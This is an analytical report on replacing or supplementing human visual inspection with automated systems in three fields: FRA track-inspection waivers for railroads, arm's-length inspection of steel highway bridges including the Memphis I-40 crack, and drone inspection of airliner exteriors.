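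The panel rejected all three in June 2024 and ordered the agency to expand the waiver. Judge Smith (2024), in the second *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, pointed out that the committee process had collapsed by then. The agency had also applied the wrong test, since the statute requires a waiver to be "consistent with railroad safety", not to improve safety. In 2021 the agency had considered the defects that machines cannot detect and granted the waiver anyway, and it never explained why it now saw them differently. The majority also read the 2021 conditions, which BNSF had met, as a promise.

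Judge James Graves agreed that the refusal was unlawful but dissented from the order to expand. He held that under the 2021 letter BNSF could apply for more territory but wasn't guaranteed approval, and noted that the agency must judge each waiver on its own safety merits. His reading seems better, since the letter said only that BNSF "may petition" for more territory. Winters on the Seattle route also differ from those on the route to Los Angeles, which is a reason to review the routes separately.

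The rulings decided whether the agency had explained its reasoning, but not whether one inspection a week is as safe as two. The 2024 opinion identified the right comparison for that question, which is between automated runs with the full schedule of visual inspections and the same automated runs with fewer visual inspections.

### The conditions of December 2025

The Federal Railroad Administration tightened most of the terms that the Association of American Railroads had requested in April 2025:

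| | Railroads' request | Waiver of 5 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Driving over or walking each main track | Once a month | Every two weeks, as before |
| Automated geometry run | At least monthly | At least monthly |
| Deadline for an ordinary defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Deadline for a serious defect | 48 hours | At once |
| Return to normal schedule after missing a target | After two months | From the next inspection week |

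The railroad must protect a defect, for instance with a speed restriction, by a deadline that runs from when a qualified person has reviewed and validated the data. If a machine crosses a bad spot at noon on Monday and the reviewer confirms the defect at noon on Wednesday, the railroad has until noon on Thursday to act on an ordinary defect. By then, trains may have crossed it at full speed for three days. An inspector who found the same defect in person would have to start remedial action immediately. The agency requires review "without unreasonable delay" but sets no limit in hours.

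The reviewer is useful because machines sometimes flag sound track. At a frog, the part of a switch where two rails cross, the recorded gage can jump even though nothing is wrong. Everything the machine flags counts as a defect unless the reviewer rejects it, so doubtful cases still count. But field verification applies only to the defects that remain. If the reviewer wrongly rejects a real defect at the desk, nobody has to visit the spot, and the defect is dropped from the railroad's score.

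That score also has a limit of 0.1 serious defects per 100 miles tested, in addition to the limit of 2.0 for all defects. Suppose a railroad tests 1,500 miles and finds 27 defects, of which 2 are serious. The overall rate is 27 ÷ 15 = 1.8, which passes. The serious rate is 2 ÷ 15 = 0.13, which fails, so inspectors must go back to two visits a week until the rate comes down.

Railroads choose how to group their lines for this calculation, and the grouping can determine whether they pass. A group with less than 1,000 miles tested fails if it has a single serious defect, but a group with 1,500 miles can have one and pass, and a group with 12,000 miles can have 12. Large groups make the rate statistically steadier, but they also let a railroad keep the reduced schedule on a line in poor condition because its other lines are good.

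The score also depends on the posted speed, because lower-speed track belongs to a lower class with looser limits. The agency explicitly prohibits railroads from improving their scores by restricting speeds before the machine runs and lifting the restrictions afterwards. It encourages early speed restrictions but requires railroads to keep them in place until they repair the track.

The waiver does not require cameras. A railroad may submit data from vision systems or ground-penetrating radar to show additional benefits, but these data do not count toward the score. The waiver replaces a person's visual inspection of the track with laser measurements, even though much of the debate is about AI.

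### Two statistics that count different things

The railroads' favourite comparison is that machines found 4.54 defects per 100 miles and inspectors found 0.01, a ratio of 454 to 1. Judge Smith quoted these numbers in 2023 and attributed them to "observation by BNSF", the company asking for the waiver. The same opinion credits the federal agency with the finding that machines found 200 defects for each one found by eye in the 2018 test programme. Rounding cannot explain the difference between the two ratios, because even if the inspectors' true rate were 0.0149, the first ratio would still be about 300 to 1.

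When the railroad association repeated the 200-to-1 figure in 2025, it specified track geometry defects, the magazine Trains reported. The machine is built to measure these defects, and people easily overlook them. Part of the gap may also come from how miles are counted. If "per 100 miles" refers to miles travelled, an inspector who covers the same 100 miles nearly nine times a month logs nearly nine times as many miles as a machine that runs once. Over that month, the inspector would find about 0.09 defects and the machine 4.54, which lowers the ratio to a still large 50 to 1 or so.

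The meaning of the union's 26 percent figure is less clear. BMWED's page about automated inspection describes 26 percent as the share of "all track related defects" that the machines can detect, but it also describes the remaining 74 percent as a share of the defects that human inspectors identify. An older BMWED page puts the figure at 25 percent and applies it to the defects defined in the federal track standards, which makes it a share of defect types. *Senators Hawley and Baldwin Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, later presents the figure as a share of all track defects again.

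The rulebook version is the most plausible. A count of types treats a common defect and a rare one alike, and has no connection with how many trains either one derails. Records that the railroads filed before starting under the waiver, as summarised by BMWED, show how different a count of actual defects looks:

| | Found by people, all kinds | Found by people, geometry only | Found by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
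| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |

Only about 2 percent of the defects the inspectors found were geometry defects. Adding those the machine found, and ignoring any overlap, brings the geometry share to 11 percent at BNSF and 7.5 percent at Union Pacific. Both shares are below the union's figure of 26 percent, which, if anything, understates how much of the inspectors' daily work lies outside what a geometry system can do.

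The same records weaken the railroads' case just as much. For geometry defects alone, the machines found 4.6 times as many as people did at BNSF and 2.2 times as many at Union Pacific, far below 200 times. At BNSF, people also found at least 42 serious geometry defects, while the machines found only 10. Inspectors passed over the track more often and could reach a defect first, and some of the defects they found may have been on switches and crossovers that the machines did not measure. Even so, the records contradict the idea that people find almost no geometry defects.

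### What the second inspection buys

Both statistics compare a machine with a person, but the waiver keeps the person and reduces the number of visits. A simple model gives a better sense of the effect of fewer visits. If a defect appears at a random moment and inspections take place every *T* days, each with a chance *p* of finding it, the defect goes undetected for an average of *T*(1/*p* − 1/2) days.

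| Visual inspections | Inspector always finds it | Finds it half the time | Finds it one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a week | 1.8 days | 5.3 days | 33 days |
| Once a week (the waiver) | 3.5 days | 10.5 days | 67 days |
| Twice a month (the request) | 7.6 days | 23 days | 144 days |

A monthly machine run that never misses finds a defect after 15 days on average, a clear improvement over 33 days for a geometry defect that people usually overlook. For a broken joint bar or a washed-out bed of stone, the machine may not help, and the average time to detection doubles. Whether the change improves safety overall depends on how fast each kind of defect gets worse and how often it derails trains, which none of the competing statistics measure. If a railroad already ran its machines every month before the waiver, the waiver does not help it detect defects any earlier.

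Railroads respond to the doubled wait by arguing that inspectors can use the data to decide where to look, and that fewer routine trips leave more time for switches, rail joints and places where two lines cross, according to FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections*. In the model, an inspector who finds a defect half the time on each of two weekly visits would need to find it 80 percent of the time on a single weekly visit to keep the average wait the same. That would be difficult, but perhaps possible if the inspector stops at the switches instead of driving past them.

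They also argue that geometry problems would be found earlier, before they grow into defects, and that inspectors, who work close to moving trains, would be injured less often. The second claim is common sense, since a person who spends less time on the track is less exposed to its dangers. The Federal Railroad Administration nevertheless wrote that it "needs data to confirm these specific conclusions" and made reporting on them optional.

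The association's best evidence is that the defect rate on track in the test programmes and waivers fell from 3.08 to 0.24, according to Trains. This 92 percent drop suggests that frequent measurement followed by repairs keeps track geometry in good condition. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of cutting visual inspections, because the rate leaves out the defects that only a person can find, and several railroads in the test programmes never went below the normal inspection schedule.

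BMWED wants railroads to run the machines more often and keep both weekly visits. Its members can also repair many defects on the spot, which a sensor cannot do. BMWED's June 2026 letter, *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did*, adds that automation shifts the decision about what to fix first from the inspector at the track to managers reading reports. BNSF's decision about load-bearing defects makes that concern hard to dismiss.

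### The first year under the waiver

Union Pacific started operating under the waiver on 29 March 2026, with about 2,200 miles of track. BNSF followed on 5 April in the southern half of its network and scheduled the northern half for 5 July, for a total of almost 24,000 miles. CSX planned to start on 1 July, on lines that serve Washington, New York, Chicago and other large cities. BMWED estimated that the waiver would then apply to nearly a third of the largest railroads' track. Norfolk Southern came under the waiver on 2 August.

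Participating railroads must report every month. In the first month, inspectors on BNSF's southern lines found 2,560 defects and the machines found 157, according to the union BMWED. Union Pacific reported about 610 found by inspectors and 90 by machines. These add up to 3,170 and 247, but the union's June letter gives first-month totals of 3,573 and 454, so its sums may be unreliable. The ratio of inspector to machine finds means little anyway, because inspectors look for every kind of defect and these machines measure only track geometry.

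Incomplete coverage is a more telling problem. According to the union BMWED, BNSF reported more than 1,000 miles of track that the machines had not tested, and Union Pacific reported more than 100. The waiver depends on monthly machine runs, so track that misses a run has lost one visual inspection a week without getting the automated test meant to replace it, unless the railroad restores the visual inspection. The union reports that this required monitoring by the federal agency.

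Three Union Pacific routes also exceeded the limit for serious defects. Union Pacific divided its track into ten groups averaging about 220 miles each. At that size, one serious defect in a monthly run gives a rate of 0.45, more than four times the limit. BNSF proposed two territories, and a territory of average size could have 11 serious defects and still pass. Union Pacific's failures may therefore be due as much to the small size of its groups as to the condition of its track. The union also counted three derailments on Union Pacific's waiver lines in just over a month. Judging whether the lost inspections mattered would require knowing what caused these derailments and how many occurred on the same lines in earlier years.

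Four trains derailed just west of Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, two of them (on 11 August and 23 October) after Norfolk Southern came under the waiver. The railroad told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using automated runs only as a supplement. If that is correct, the derailments are not evidence against the reduced schedule, because the track was not on it. They would show that trains can still derail on track that gets both kinds of inspection, whatever caused these four.

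The federal agency plans to review the results after the first year and decide whether to allow even fewer visual inspections. The monthly reports will help only if railroads inspect less often. As the agency notes in its letter, a railroad that keeps the old inspection schedule provides no evidence that fewer inspections are safe.

### The proposal in Congress

Opponents of the waiver want to take the decision away from the agency. In March 2026 Representative Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat, introduced the Secure Tracks Act in the House, and Senators Tammy Baldwin and Josh Hawley sponsored a Senate version. On 21 May the House transportation committee voted 35 to 31 to add the act's main provisions to a large transportation bill, the BUILD America 250 Act. Roll Call's *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee* (2026) reported that nearly all Democrats and a few Republicans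 supported the amendment. Sam Graves, the committee's Republican chairman, argued during the session that automated inspections "catch issues on the tracks that are invisible to the naked eye".

*Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026) would require two visual inspections a week on main lines of Class 3 and above, with at least a day between them. Railroads would have to act on a defect immediately, whether a person or a machine found it, which could close the gap the waiver leaves before data are reviewed. They would also have to run geometry systems on most classes of track, but the minimum for Class 5 would be four runs a year, compared with twelve under the waiver.

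Another clause would prohibit waivers of federal railroad safety rules when the alternative inspection method "fails to identify or detect all defect conditions" that the agency recognises as unsafe. No single method could pass that test. Even visual inspection misses flaws inside the rail. Supporters could argue that machine runs combined with weekly visits count as one method. If regulators or courts read the clause more narrowly, it would block a waiver for a machine that misses one minor type of defect, even if the machine finds far more of the dangerous ones.

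BMWED (2026) called the vote "one step in a larger fight", since both chambers still have to pass the amendment. In August the larger bill was unfinished and the Senate had not released its own version, according to Roads & Bridges' *Senate Proposes IIJA Extension as Congress Buys More Time*. Senators voted that month to extend the existing transportation law to 11 December, but the House still had to agree.

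## Steel highway bridges in the United States

The National Bridge Inspection Standards, federal rules that the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) oversees, apply to highway bridges longer than 20 feet on public roads in the United States. States are responsible for most of the inspections, though they often hire engineering firms to do them. Routine inspections are usually done every two years, and inspectors do much of the work by eye from the deck, the ground or the water. For certain steel parts, however, the standards require an inspector to examine the entire part from within arm's length.

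Owners of these bridges cannot get the kind of waiver railroads obtained. FHWA lets them use drones during an inspection but does not accept drones in place of the inspector. The evidence that inspectors reliably find small cracks at arm's length is weaker than such a firm rule suggests. Inspectors also missed a very large crack in an interstate bridge at Memphis, which was discovered in 2021.

### Why one broken part can bring down a span

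The rule applies to what engineers used to call fracture-critical members. The current name is nonredundant steel tension member. eCFR's *§ 650.305 Definitions*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, describes it as a main steel part that is at least partly in tension, meaning that the load stretches it, and whose failure could bring down some or all of the bridge. Such a part lacks three kinds of backup:

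- Load path redundancy means that there are enough main members side by side for the others to hold the bridge up if one breaks.
- System redundancy means that the structure as a whole stays up after a main member breaks, even though it has few of them.
- Internal redundancy means that the member consists of several components, so a fracture in one does not run through the rest.

A bridge with only two girders is the standard example. Traffic bends each girder downward, which stretches its lower edge at midspan and its upper edge over the supports. This tension opens cracks and helps them grow. If a crack breaks through a stretched edge, the other girder may be unable to take the extra load, and the Texas Department of Transportation's *Nonredundant Steel Tension Members* warns that owners can expect a full or partial collapse. In a bridge with six girders, the neighbouring girders would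 probably hold the bridge up.

The concern goes back to 1967, when the Silver Bridge fell into the Ohio River after a single steel link in its suspension chain broke, killing 46 people. Bonachera Martin (2023), in a conference presentation, describes the fracture control plan that followed in 1978, which combined tougher requirements for design and materials, closer checks in the fabrication shop and inspections of the finished bridge. In 1987 Congress expanded the federal programme to include special inspections of fracture-critical members.

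The Silver Bridge collapse supports the first two parts of that plan more than it supports inspection. The crack that caused it was tiny and lay inside a joint, where nobody could have seen it without taking the joint apart. Hands-on inspection works only if a crack reaches a visible surface and grows slowly enough for someone to find it before the steel breaks.

According to FHWA's *Questions and Answers on the National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2023), the arm's-length rule exists because most fatigue cracks, which grow under repeated loading, start near the ends of welds, and inspectors can see them while they are short only from close up. On a hollow box-shaped beam, the inspector must examine the outside and any accessible inside surfaces. If the box is too small to crawl through, FHWA recommends viewing the inside with mirrors, borescopes (thin cameras on a tube) or other remote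 tools.

The usual interval between these inspections is 24 months. TxDOT's *Reduced Inspection Interval* shortens it to 6 or 12 months in Texas for members in poor condition. Since 2022, owners have been able to extend it to 48 months for low-risk members. FHWA's *National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2022), the notice that explains the current rules, describes a dispute over this change. Two commenters wanted intervals of 72 and 96 months and cited research from Purdue University, while two others opposed anything beyond 24 months. The agency called 48 months a step toward the longer intervals and argued that a high consequence of failure can be acceptable if failure is very unlikely.

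Under eCFR's *§ 650.313 Inspection procedures*, a state can also avoid the hands-on, arm's-length inspection of a member by demonstrating that the member has system or internal redundancy. It must use a nationally recognised method and procedures that FHWA has approved, and it must still inspect the member in other ways. The exemption depends on what would happen if the steel broke, so a state with a far better way of finding cracks would still have to send an inspector within arm's length if it could not show that the bridge would survive one.

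### What FHWA allows drones to do

FHWA says proven technologies may "supplement but not supplant" inspectors and their methods. It gives several reasons not to rely on drones alone. A drone cannot tap a surface to check whether the material is sound, and it may miss the bridge's movement or noise under traffic. Engineers also need the dimensions of any defect to calculate how much weight the bridge can carry, and getting them may require physical measurement. Poor light and dirt can hide damage from a camera, and a drone near the road can distract drivers.

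These reasons are stronger for a bridge as a whole than for cracks in steel. Tapping is mainly useful for concrete. The legal definition of a hands-on inspection requires "visual techniques" within arm's length of the member and makes other tests optional. A drone with a good camera, hovering at the same distance, might get much of the same view. An inspector looking for cracks has the advantage of being able to scrape off rust, move a lamp around or look again from another angle, and then test a line that might be a crack on the spot.

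The agency is less strict about routine inspections. It lists drones alongside ladders, cranes and rigging as equipment an inspector may use to see each part of the bridge. But the qualified team leader must be at the bridge and take an active part throughout the inspection, as ENR noted in its coverage of the rule, so an owner cannot send only a drone pilot and have an engineer review the footage later from an office.

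The agency has gone further with underwater inspections. In guidance updated in April 2024, it accepts sonar and similar imaging for the first level, a broad check, but a diver must still do the more detailed second level. FHWA based this on a 2018 study, which found that sonar worked well for broad surveys and in conditions dangerous to divers but had not been shown to identify some smaller defects. "Supplement but not supplant" is therefore not absolute, since FHWA let imaging take over one part of the work after its abilities had been tested.

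No similar arrangement exists for the arm's-length inspection of steel. When commenters on the 2019 proposed rule asked how the agency would approve exceptions to traditional methods, it replied in the 2022 notice that it did not intend to approve any. An owner who wants to try a new technology should also inspect with a proven method, and may compare the results. This means paying for two inspections, but it allows the side-by-side comparison that the railroad test programmes did not always provide.

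FHWA promotes drones. In a current fact sheet, it reports that state transportation departments have saved more than 50 percent and that drones reduce lane closures and the need for workers to enter dangerous places. The sheet covers many uses besides bridges, including herbicide spraying, so the figure is weak evidence of savings on steel inspection. The National Academies found that state agencies were hesitant about drones, partly because of cost and doubts about how they compare with traditional methods. The agencies were also unsure whether they could use drone images in an inspection report.

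### How well inspectors find cracks

In 2001 FHWA published a large study of visual inspection, on which its own rules depend. This method had been the main technique since the standards began in 1971, but nobody had comprehensively tested its reliability on highway bridges. In the study, 49 state inspectors from 25 states carried out ten tasks at seven test bridges.

Inspectors rate the condition of a bridge's main components on a scale from 0 to 9, and in one study their ratings of the same bridges varied widely. The researchers estimated that only 68 percent of ratings would fall within one point of the average, and 95 percent within two. Such differences can affect how often a bridge is inspected. Under the current standards, a bridge needs ratings of at least 6, among other conditions, to qualify for routine inspections every 48 months under the simplified method. A component whose true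 rating is 5 could get a 6 from one inspector and a 4 from another.

The results for cracks were much worse. Inspectors usually noticed widespread deterioration, but only about 4 percent of the weld inspections correctly identified a crack. These were in-depth inspections, which are supposed to find defects that a routine visit would miss. FHWA is right that a drone cannot tap concrete to find hollow areas, but few teams in its own study mapped those areas accurately in a concrete deck, even by tapping.

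Purdue University later ran a more focused test, which Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019) describe in *Probability of detection study for visual inspection of steel bridges* as probably the first statistically significant study of its kind in the United States. The test produced the arm's-length curve that Kompanets and colleagues later compared with their neural network.

Researchers built a mock bridge with three girders and two 40-foot spans, and mounted test pieces 25 feet above the ground. Some of the steel was painted, and some was weathering steel, which forms a protective layer of rust. According to a project summary by Lloyd, working bridge inspectors examined the pieces by eye alone, from ordinary access equipment. The researchers knew where the fatigue cracks were, so they could count how many the inspectors missed.

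According to a curve fitted to the results of 30 hands-on inspections, an inspector has about an even chance of finding a crack 27 millimetres (roughly an inch) long. For a 90 percent chance, the crack must be about five times as long. Campbell also reported large differences between inspectors, so a bridge owner who relies on the average may get an inspector who is much better or much worse.

The Purdue results look far better than those from 2001, but the two tests are hard to compare. They used different cracks and settings, and the Purdue inspectors worked on a purpose-built structure. People probably search harder on a test bridge than they do after inspecting several real bridges in the same week. Both sets of results still show that inspectors can miss short cracks within arm's length.

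The standards do little to address differences between inspectors. They set the inspection method, frequency and qualifications, but they don't set a required level of performance. To lead an inspection of nonredundant members, a person needs experience and a score of at least 70 percent on the final test of a special training course, but no rule requires them to show what share of real cracks they can find. Purdue's mock bridge shows that this share can be measured.

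Repeated inspections make up for some of the misses. Suppose a crack is 10 millimetres long at one inspection, 50 at the next and 100 at the third. The Purdue curve gives detection rates of 42, 62 and 81 percent. The chance that inspectors miss it every time is

0.58 × 0.38 × 0.19 ≈ 0.04,

or about 4 percent. If a 48-month interval removes the middle inspection, the chance rises to 11 percent. The growth rate here is invented, and some cracks grow much faster. The calculation also assumes that each inspection is a fresh attempt, so that missing the crack once does not make another miss more likely.

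### Tests for drones

There is less evidence about drones than about human inspectors. *Development of an Integrated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Validation Center* (Connor and Capa Salinas, 2025) reports that bridge owners have had no standard tests, do not know what drones can detect, and have had to rely on claims from vendors and consultants. With support from FHWA and ten state transportation departments, the researchers developed a set of tests to fill the gap.

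In one test, the pilot flies the drone through a chamber that resembles the awkward spaces of a bridge. The chamber contains steel and concrete elements, resolution charts and images with four-digit codes. The drone's results determine which of three certification levels it gets. Other tests vary the temperature and wind, and a practical test takes place under conditions like those of a real inspection. Connor and Capa Salinas advise owners not to use untested technology on their bridges.

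This kind of test would show an owner whether a drone can get close enough and hold steady enough to record fine detail, but it would not by itself show whether the drone finds more cracks than a person does. To establish that, researchers would have to send inspectors and drones to the same cracks without disclosing the cracks' locations, and count both detections and false calls. The comparison by Kompanets and colleagues does not meet this standard because its human curves came from other studies with different cracks.

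The Purdue mock bridge would be a good place to test drones directly against inspectors, because it already has known cracks and results from 30 human inspections. Until someone runs that test, FHWA has good reason not to let drones replace inspectors on nonredundant members, but it is also hard to know how much safety this restriction adds.

### The crack at Memphis

The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 across the Mississippi between Memphis, Tennessee, and West Memphis, Arkansas. Its main spans are tied arches. The weight of the road pushes the feet of each arch outward, and long steel boxes called tie girders hold them together, as a string holds a bow. The girders are therefore in tension, and losing one could bring down the span.

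On 11 May 2021, a crew from the engineering firm Michael Baker International found a fracture in one of the ties while inspecting the bridge. The crack had cut through part of the steel box, and the remaining steel was carrying the load. An inspector called 911 to have the traffic stopped. The authorities closed the bridge and, for several days, the river beneath it. Cars and trucks did not start to return until the end of July.

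The crack had been there for years. Within days of the closure, the Arkansas Department of Transportation confirmed that drone footage from May 2019 showed damage at the same place. A photograph a boater took from the river in 2016 also appears to show the crack, which would mean it was visible for almost five years. A later forensic investigation traced the fracture to a weld made when the girder was fabricated. The bridge opened in 1973, five years before the fracture control plan tightened the rules for such work.

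Arkansas was responsible for inspecting the bridge, and its inspectors had visited repeatedly during those years. The department said that one employee had failed to report the crack in both 2019 and 2020, and fired him. His firing does not explain how someone could miss such a large crack twice.

On the Purdue detection curve, an inspector at arm's length finds a 300-millimetre crack more than 99 percent of the time, although that figure extrapolates beyond the cracks in the test. The crack was visible in a photograph taken from the river, so it was almost certainly at least that long. If inspectors had examined that part of the girder at arm's length in both inspections, the chance of missing the crack twice would have been less than one in 10,000. It is much more likely that nobody examined it up close.

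A detection curve describes what happens when an inspector looks at the right place. The chance of finding a crack on a real bridge also depends on whether the inspector gets there. This changes the arithmetic for repeated inspections, because a person who skips a difficult stretch once may well skip it again. In the earlier example, three inspections missed a growing crack about 4 percent of the time. If there is a one-in-ten chance that none of the three reaches the crack, the figure becomes

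0.10 + 0.90 × 0.04 ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percent. Making the inspectors better at spotting cracks cannot bring it below 10 percent. Sending a different person, or giving the same person a different route, might.

The federal standards ensured that Arkansas would send an inspector to the bridge, but they could not ensure that the inspector would look at the right weld.

Since 2004 the standards have required two safeguards, quality control and quality assurance. In quality control, a second person checks the report before it is final. Quality assurance generally involves sending an independent team to reinspect a sample of bridges. Neither is well suited to catching a missed crack on a particular bridge. A report that leaves out a crack can look just like a report on a sound girder, so a reviewer at a desk has nothing to correct. And if a state reinspected a random 5 percent of its bridges each year,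 the average wait for any one bridge would be 20 years.

### Whether software could have caught it

Memphis is an unusually good case for automated detection because the 2019 footage already showed the damage. We can only infer whether software would have flagged it.

Current software would probably have detected the crack in the video. The network trained by Kompanets and colleagues has an estimated detection rate of 95 percent for cracks 300 millimetres long. Video also gives the software several chances to detect a crack, since the same stretch of girder usually appears in many frames. But these frames are similar, so if the light or angle is bad in one, it may be bad in all of them.

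There are two reasons to be less confident. The network was trained on close photographs of fatigue cracks, and a fracture with a visible gap, filmed from farther away, may look different from those. Its performance also falls sharply as the image gets coarser. A bridge owner would have had a harder time in 2019 than today, because suitable software was less mature and few agencies used it.

The software's false calls would have been manageable. Taking one frame per second from a 20-minute video would have produced 1,200 images to search. At the 20 percent false-call rate in the Kompanets test, the software would have wrongly flagged about 240 of them. A person spending 30 seconds on each would have needed two hours, which is little compared with closing an interstate bridge for almost three months. That person would still have had to recognise the real crack among the false ones and send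 someone to check it.

But an engineer looking for cracks in the same video could probably have found this one without software, since people easily recognised the damage once they went back to the footage. In 2019, no routine required a person or a program to search every image of the ties. Software is useful here because it makes such a search practical every time, including on footage recorded for another purpose.

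None of this would require FHWA to give up the arm's-length rule. Its guidance already permits drones and image analysis as a supplement, and the Memphis crack was large enough for them to catch. Connor and Capa Salinas point out that drone images also create a record that later inspectors can check for defects earlier ones overlooked. A state could also require a dated close-up photograph of every critical weld, taken by the inspector or a drone. A reviewer could then see which welds nobody had photographed and send the inspector back before accepting the report.

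## Airliner exteriors inspected by drone

Some airlines are allowed to use drone photographs in place of a person's close-up look at an aircraft's surface, a substitution FHWA does not accept on steel bridges. The permission covers only some exterior inspections, often after a lightning strike, and technicians still have to judge the photographs. Drone makers want software to do part of that judging next, which would be a bigger change than replacing the lift an inspector stands on.

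### The manual, the inspector and the release

Under aircraft maintenance rules, the inspection method comes from the maintenance manual, which the manufacturer writes for each type of aircraft. Task cards based on the manual list which areas to check, how closely and with what tools. American rules also allow other methods that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts, so an airline can introduce a drone before the manufacturer does.

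A qualified person then performs the task and signs for it. An authorised person releases the aircraft to service by certifying that the required work is complete. The two may be different people. In an example from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), an inspector tests an engine and signs the work order, and certifying staff then release the engine.

If a drone only takes pictures, the inspection method changes but the rules still require both signatures. Software that decides whether a mark is damage is harder to fit into these rules because it would do part of the qualified person's work.

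Manufacturers and airlines plan scheduled maintenance with a method called MSG-3, which has three levels of inspection:

- In a general visual inspection, a person looks for obvious damage, failure or irregularity from within touching distance, in ordinary light such as daylight, hangar lighting or a flashlight.
- In a detailed inspection, a person examines a particular part intensively, usually with extra light and aids such as mirrors or magnifiers, and may clean the surface or feel it by hand.
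- In a special detailed inspection, a person uses a specialised technique such as ultrasound or eddy current, which finds cracks by the way they disturb an electric current in the metal. This may mean taking parts off the aircraft.

Regulators and manufacturers have so far accepted drones mainly for general visual inspections of the exterior, including checks for lightning damage. The definition of a general visual inspection requires the inspector to be within touching distance of the aircraft but not to touch it, so a sharp photograph can plausibly replace the inspector's view. However, an inspector at the aircraft can feel whether a mark is a scratch or just dirt, as Mighty (2023) points out in *Autonomous Drone Assisted Aircraft Inspections*, an MIT thesis written during an internship at Boeing. Someone reviewing photographs has to go back to the aircraft to find out.

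The two more intensive levels of inspection still generally need a person's hands or an instrument. The French drone maker Donecle is developing one drone that measures dents with a sensor and another that heats composite panels and looks for hidden damage with a thermal camera. Dejan Borota, chief executive of its Dutch rival Mainblades, doubts that a sensor will stay accurate on a vibrating drone. He also said in Aviation Week's early 2025 article *Aircraft Inspections With Drones Accelerate Toward Next Evolution* that an infrared camera might reveal something inside the structure that a general visual inspection does not cover, and the airline might then have to ground the aircraft. BNSF had a similar reason for not training its track cameras to find load-bearing defects.

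### Delta's lightning inspections

Delta Air Lines began seriously exploring drones in 2017 and chose Mainblades as its partner in 2021. It sent the FAA test data in autumn 2023, and the agency accepted its plan in February 2024. That June, Delta added drone inspections to the maintenance manual for its whole mainline fleet of about 900 aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Delta Obtains FAA Acceptance For Drone Inspections On Mainline Fleet*. The FAA office that oversees Delta granted the acceptance for Delta's procedure, so other airlines cannot use it.

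Delta first used drones to inspect aircraft for lightning damage. A strike can leave small burns far apart on the skin, many of them on top of the fuselage or on the tail, where an inspector would need a lift. The inspection is also unplanned, so every hour it takes can delay a flight. When storms grounded several Delta aircraft in the summer of 2024, the drones let the airline inspect more of them at once.

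The drone flies autonomously around the aircraft and takes a set number of overlapping photographs. Technicians review every photograph, starting while the drone is still in the air. Delta explains in *Industry first* that technicians and inspectors use the photographs to decide whether the aircraft is airworthy, "much like they have historically".

Delta ran an experiment to show that the drone method was equivalent to the traditional one. It compared the two across different shifts, technicians and aircraft types, and invited the FAA to watch. Delta's public accounts describe the experiment's design but do not include how many defects each method found or missed.

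Airbus added a Donecle drone inspection to the A320 maintenance manual as an alternative to the manual check for lightning damage. According to AviTrader's *Donecle announces new AMM task for A320 aircraft*, the change followed three years of analysis, laboratory tests on panels with several paint schemes, and trials in which five airlines inspected aircraft both manually and by drone. The FAA and EASA saw the data and gave feedback. The drone task covers the upper parts of the aircraft and excludes most of the underside.

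The laboratory panels are stronger evidence than the airline trials if the researchers knew where the damage was and could count what the photographs missed. The trials could show that two methods agreed, but the comparison would not reveal damage that both missed.

Delta reports that its drones photograph a narrowbody airliner in under 90 minutes, while a manual inspection takes about 16 labour hours. The drone figure excludes the time people spend reviewing the photographs. Borota estimates that reviewers need 20 to 30 seconds per photograph. At 25 seconds each, 400 photographs take 2.8 hours and 1,000 take almost seven. AviTrader reports a much quicker review for the A320 task, one to two hours for about 1,000 images, or roughly 4 to 7 seconds each. That may be enough for a person looking only for burn marks, but it leaves little time to notice anything else.

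### Jet Aviation and the approvals that followed

In 2024, Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation approved a broader use of drones, allowing Jet Aviation, which maintains business aircraft, to use drones and AI for general visual inspections, not only those that follow a particular event. Donald reports in *Drones and AI Approved for Jet Aviation’s Aircraft Inspection Services* that the company had first used the system for work that regulators do not control, such as paint checks and pre-sale surveys. The approval covers three Gulfstream models and a range of larger business aircraft.

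Jet Aviation's approval is probably no more radical than Delta's, despite the mention of AI. Donald does not specify who reviews the software's findings, but Borota said in early 2025 that current approvals still required people to look through the photographs, so a technician most likely makes the decision at Jet Aviation too.

By then the FAA had also authorised United Airlines to use drones for conditional inspections, which follow an event such as a lightning strike. Singapore had authorised the maintenance company ST Engineering, and Boeing had added drones to its 737 manual. In April 2026, JetBlue's supplier announced that the airline would start by using drones to inspect for lightning and hail damage in New York, Orlando and Boston, and later use them for scheduled inspections, according to AeroMorning's *Barfield Supports JetBlue with Drone Solution* (2026). Scheduled inspections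 are more demanding because the reviewer has to look for every kind of obvious damage instead of one.

An airline that wants to use drones can follow a task in the aircraft manufacturer's manual or seek its own approval. The manufacturer's task is valid worldwide, but only for one aircraft type and one kind of inspection. An airline's own approval can cover its whole fleet, but the airline has to prove equivalence itself. Matthieu Claybrough, Donecle's chief executive, told Aviation Week that the manufacturer also carries more of the responsibility for the method when an airline follows the manual's task.

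This has taken longer than the industry expected. In *Innovation takes aircraft visual inspections to new heights* (2018), Airbus predicted that its drone system would be available by the end of that year, once EASA had approved it. DroneXL (2026) noted in April that the FAA had not said whether each new airline would have to repeat Delta's process.

As of late 2026, no aviation authority appears to have let software clear an aircraft without a person reviewing the images. By early 2025, nobody in Singapore had asked to use AI in drone inspections. Alan Foo of the Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore told Aviation Week that an applicant would have to show a result "similar or better" than an inspection by an aircraft engineer. Meeting that performance standard requires good data on how well both the software and the engineer perform.

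### AI on aircraft skins

Most of the vendors' figures are about speed. Mainblades hopes AI will cut the time needed to review a photograph to less than 10 seconds, and Korean Air reports that its four-drone swarm takes 75 percent less time than a single drone. On accuracy, Claybrough claims that AI finds small cracks and lightning strikes better than people do, while technicians are better at spotting unusual damage. This is plausible, but he gave no counts of missed damage or false calls to support it.

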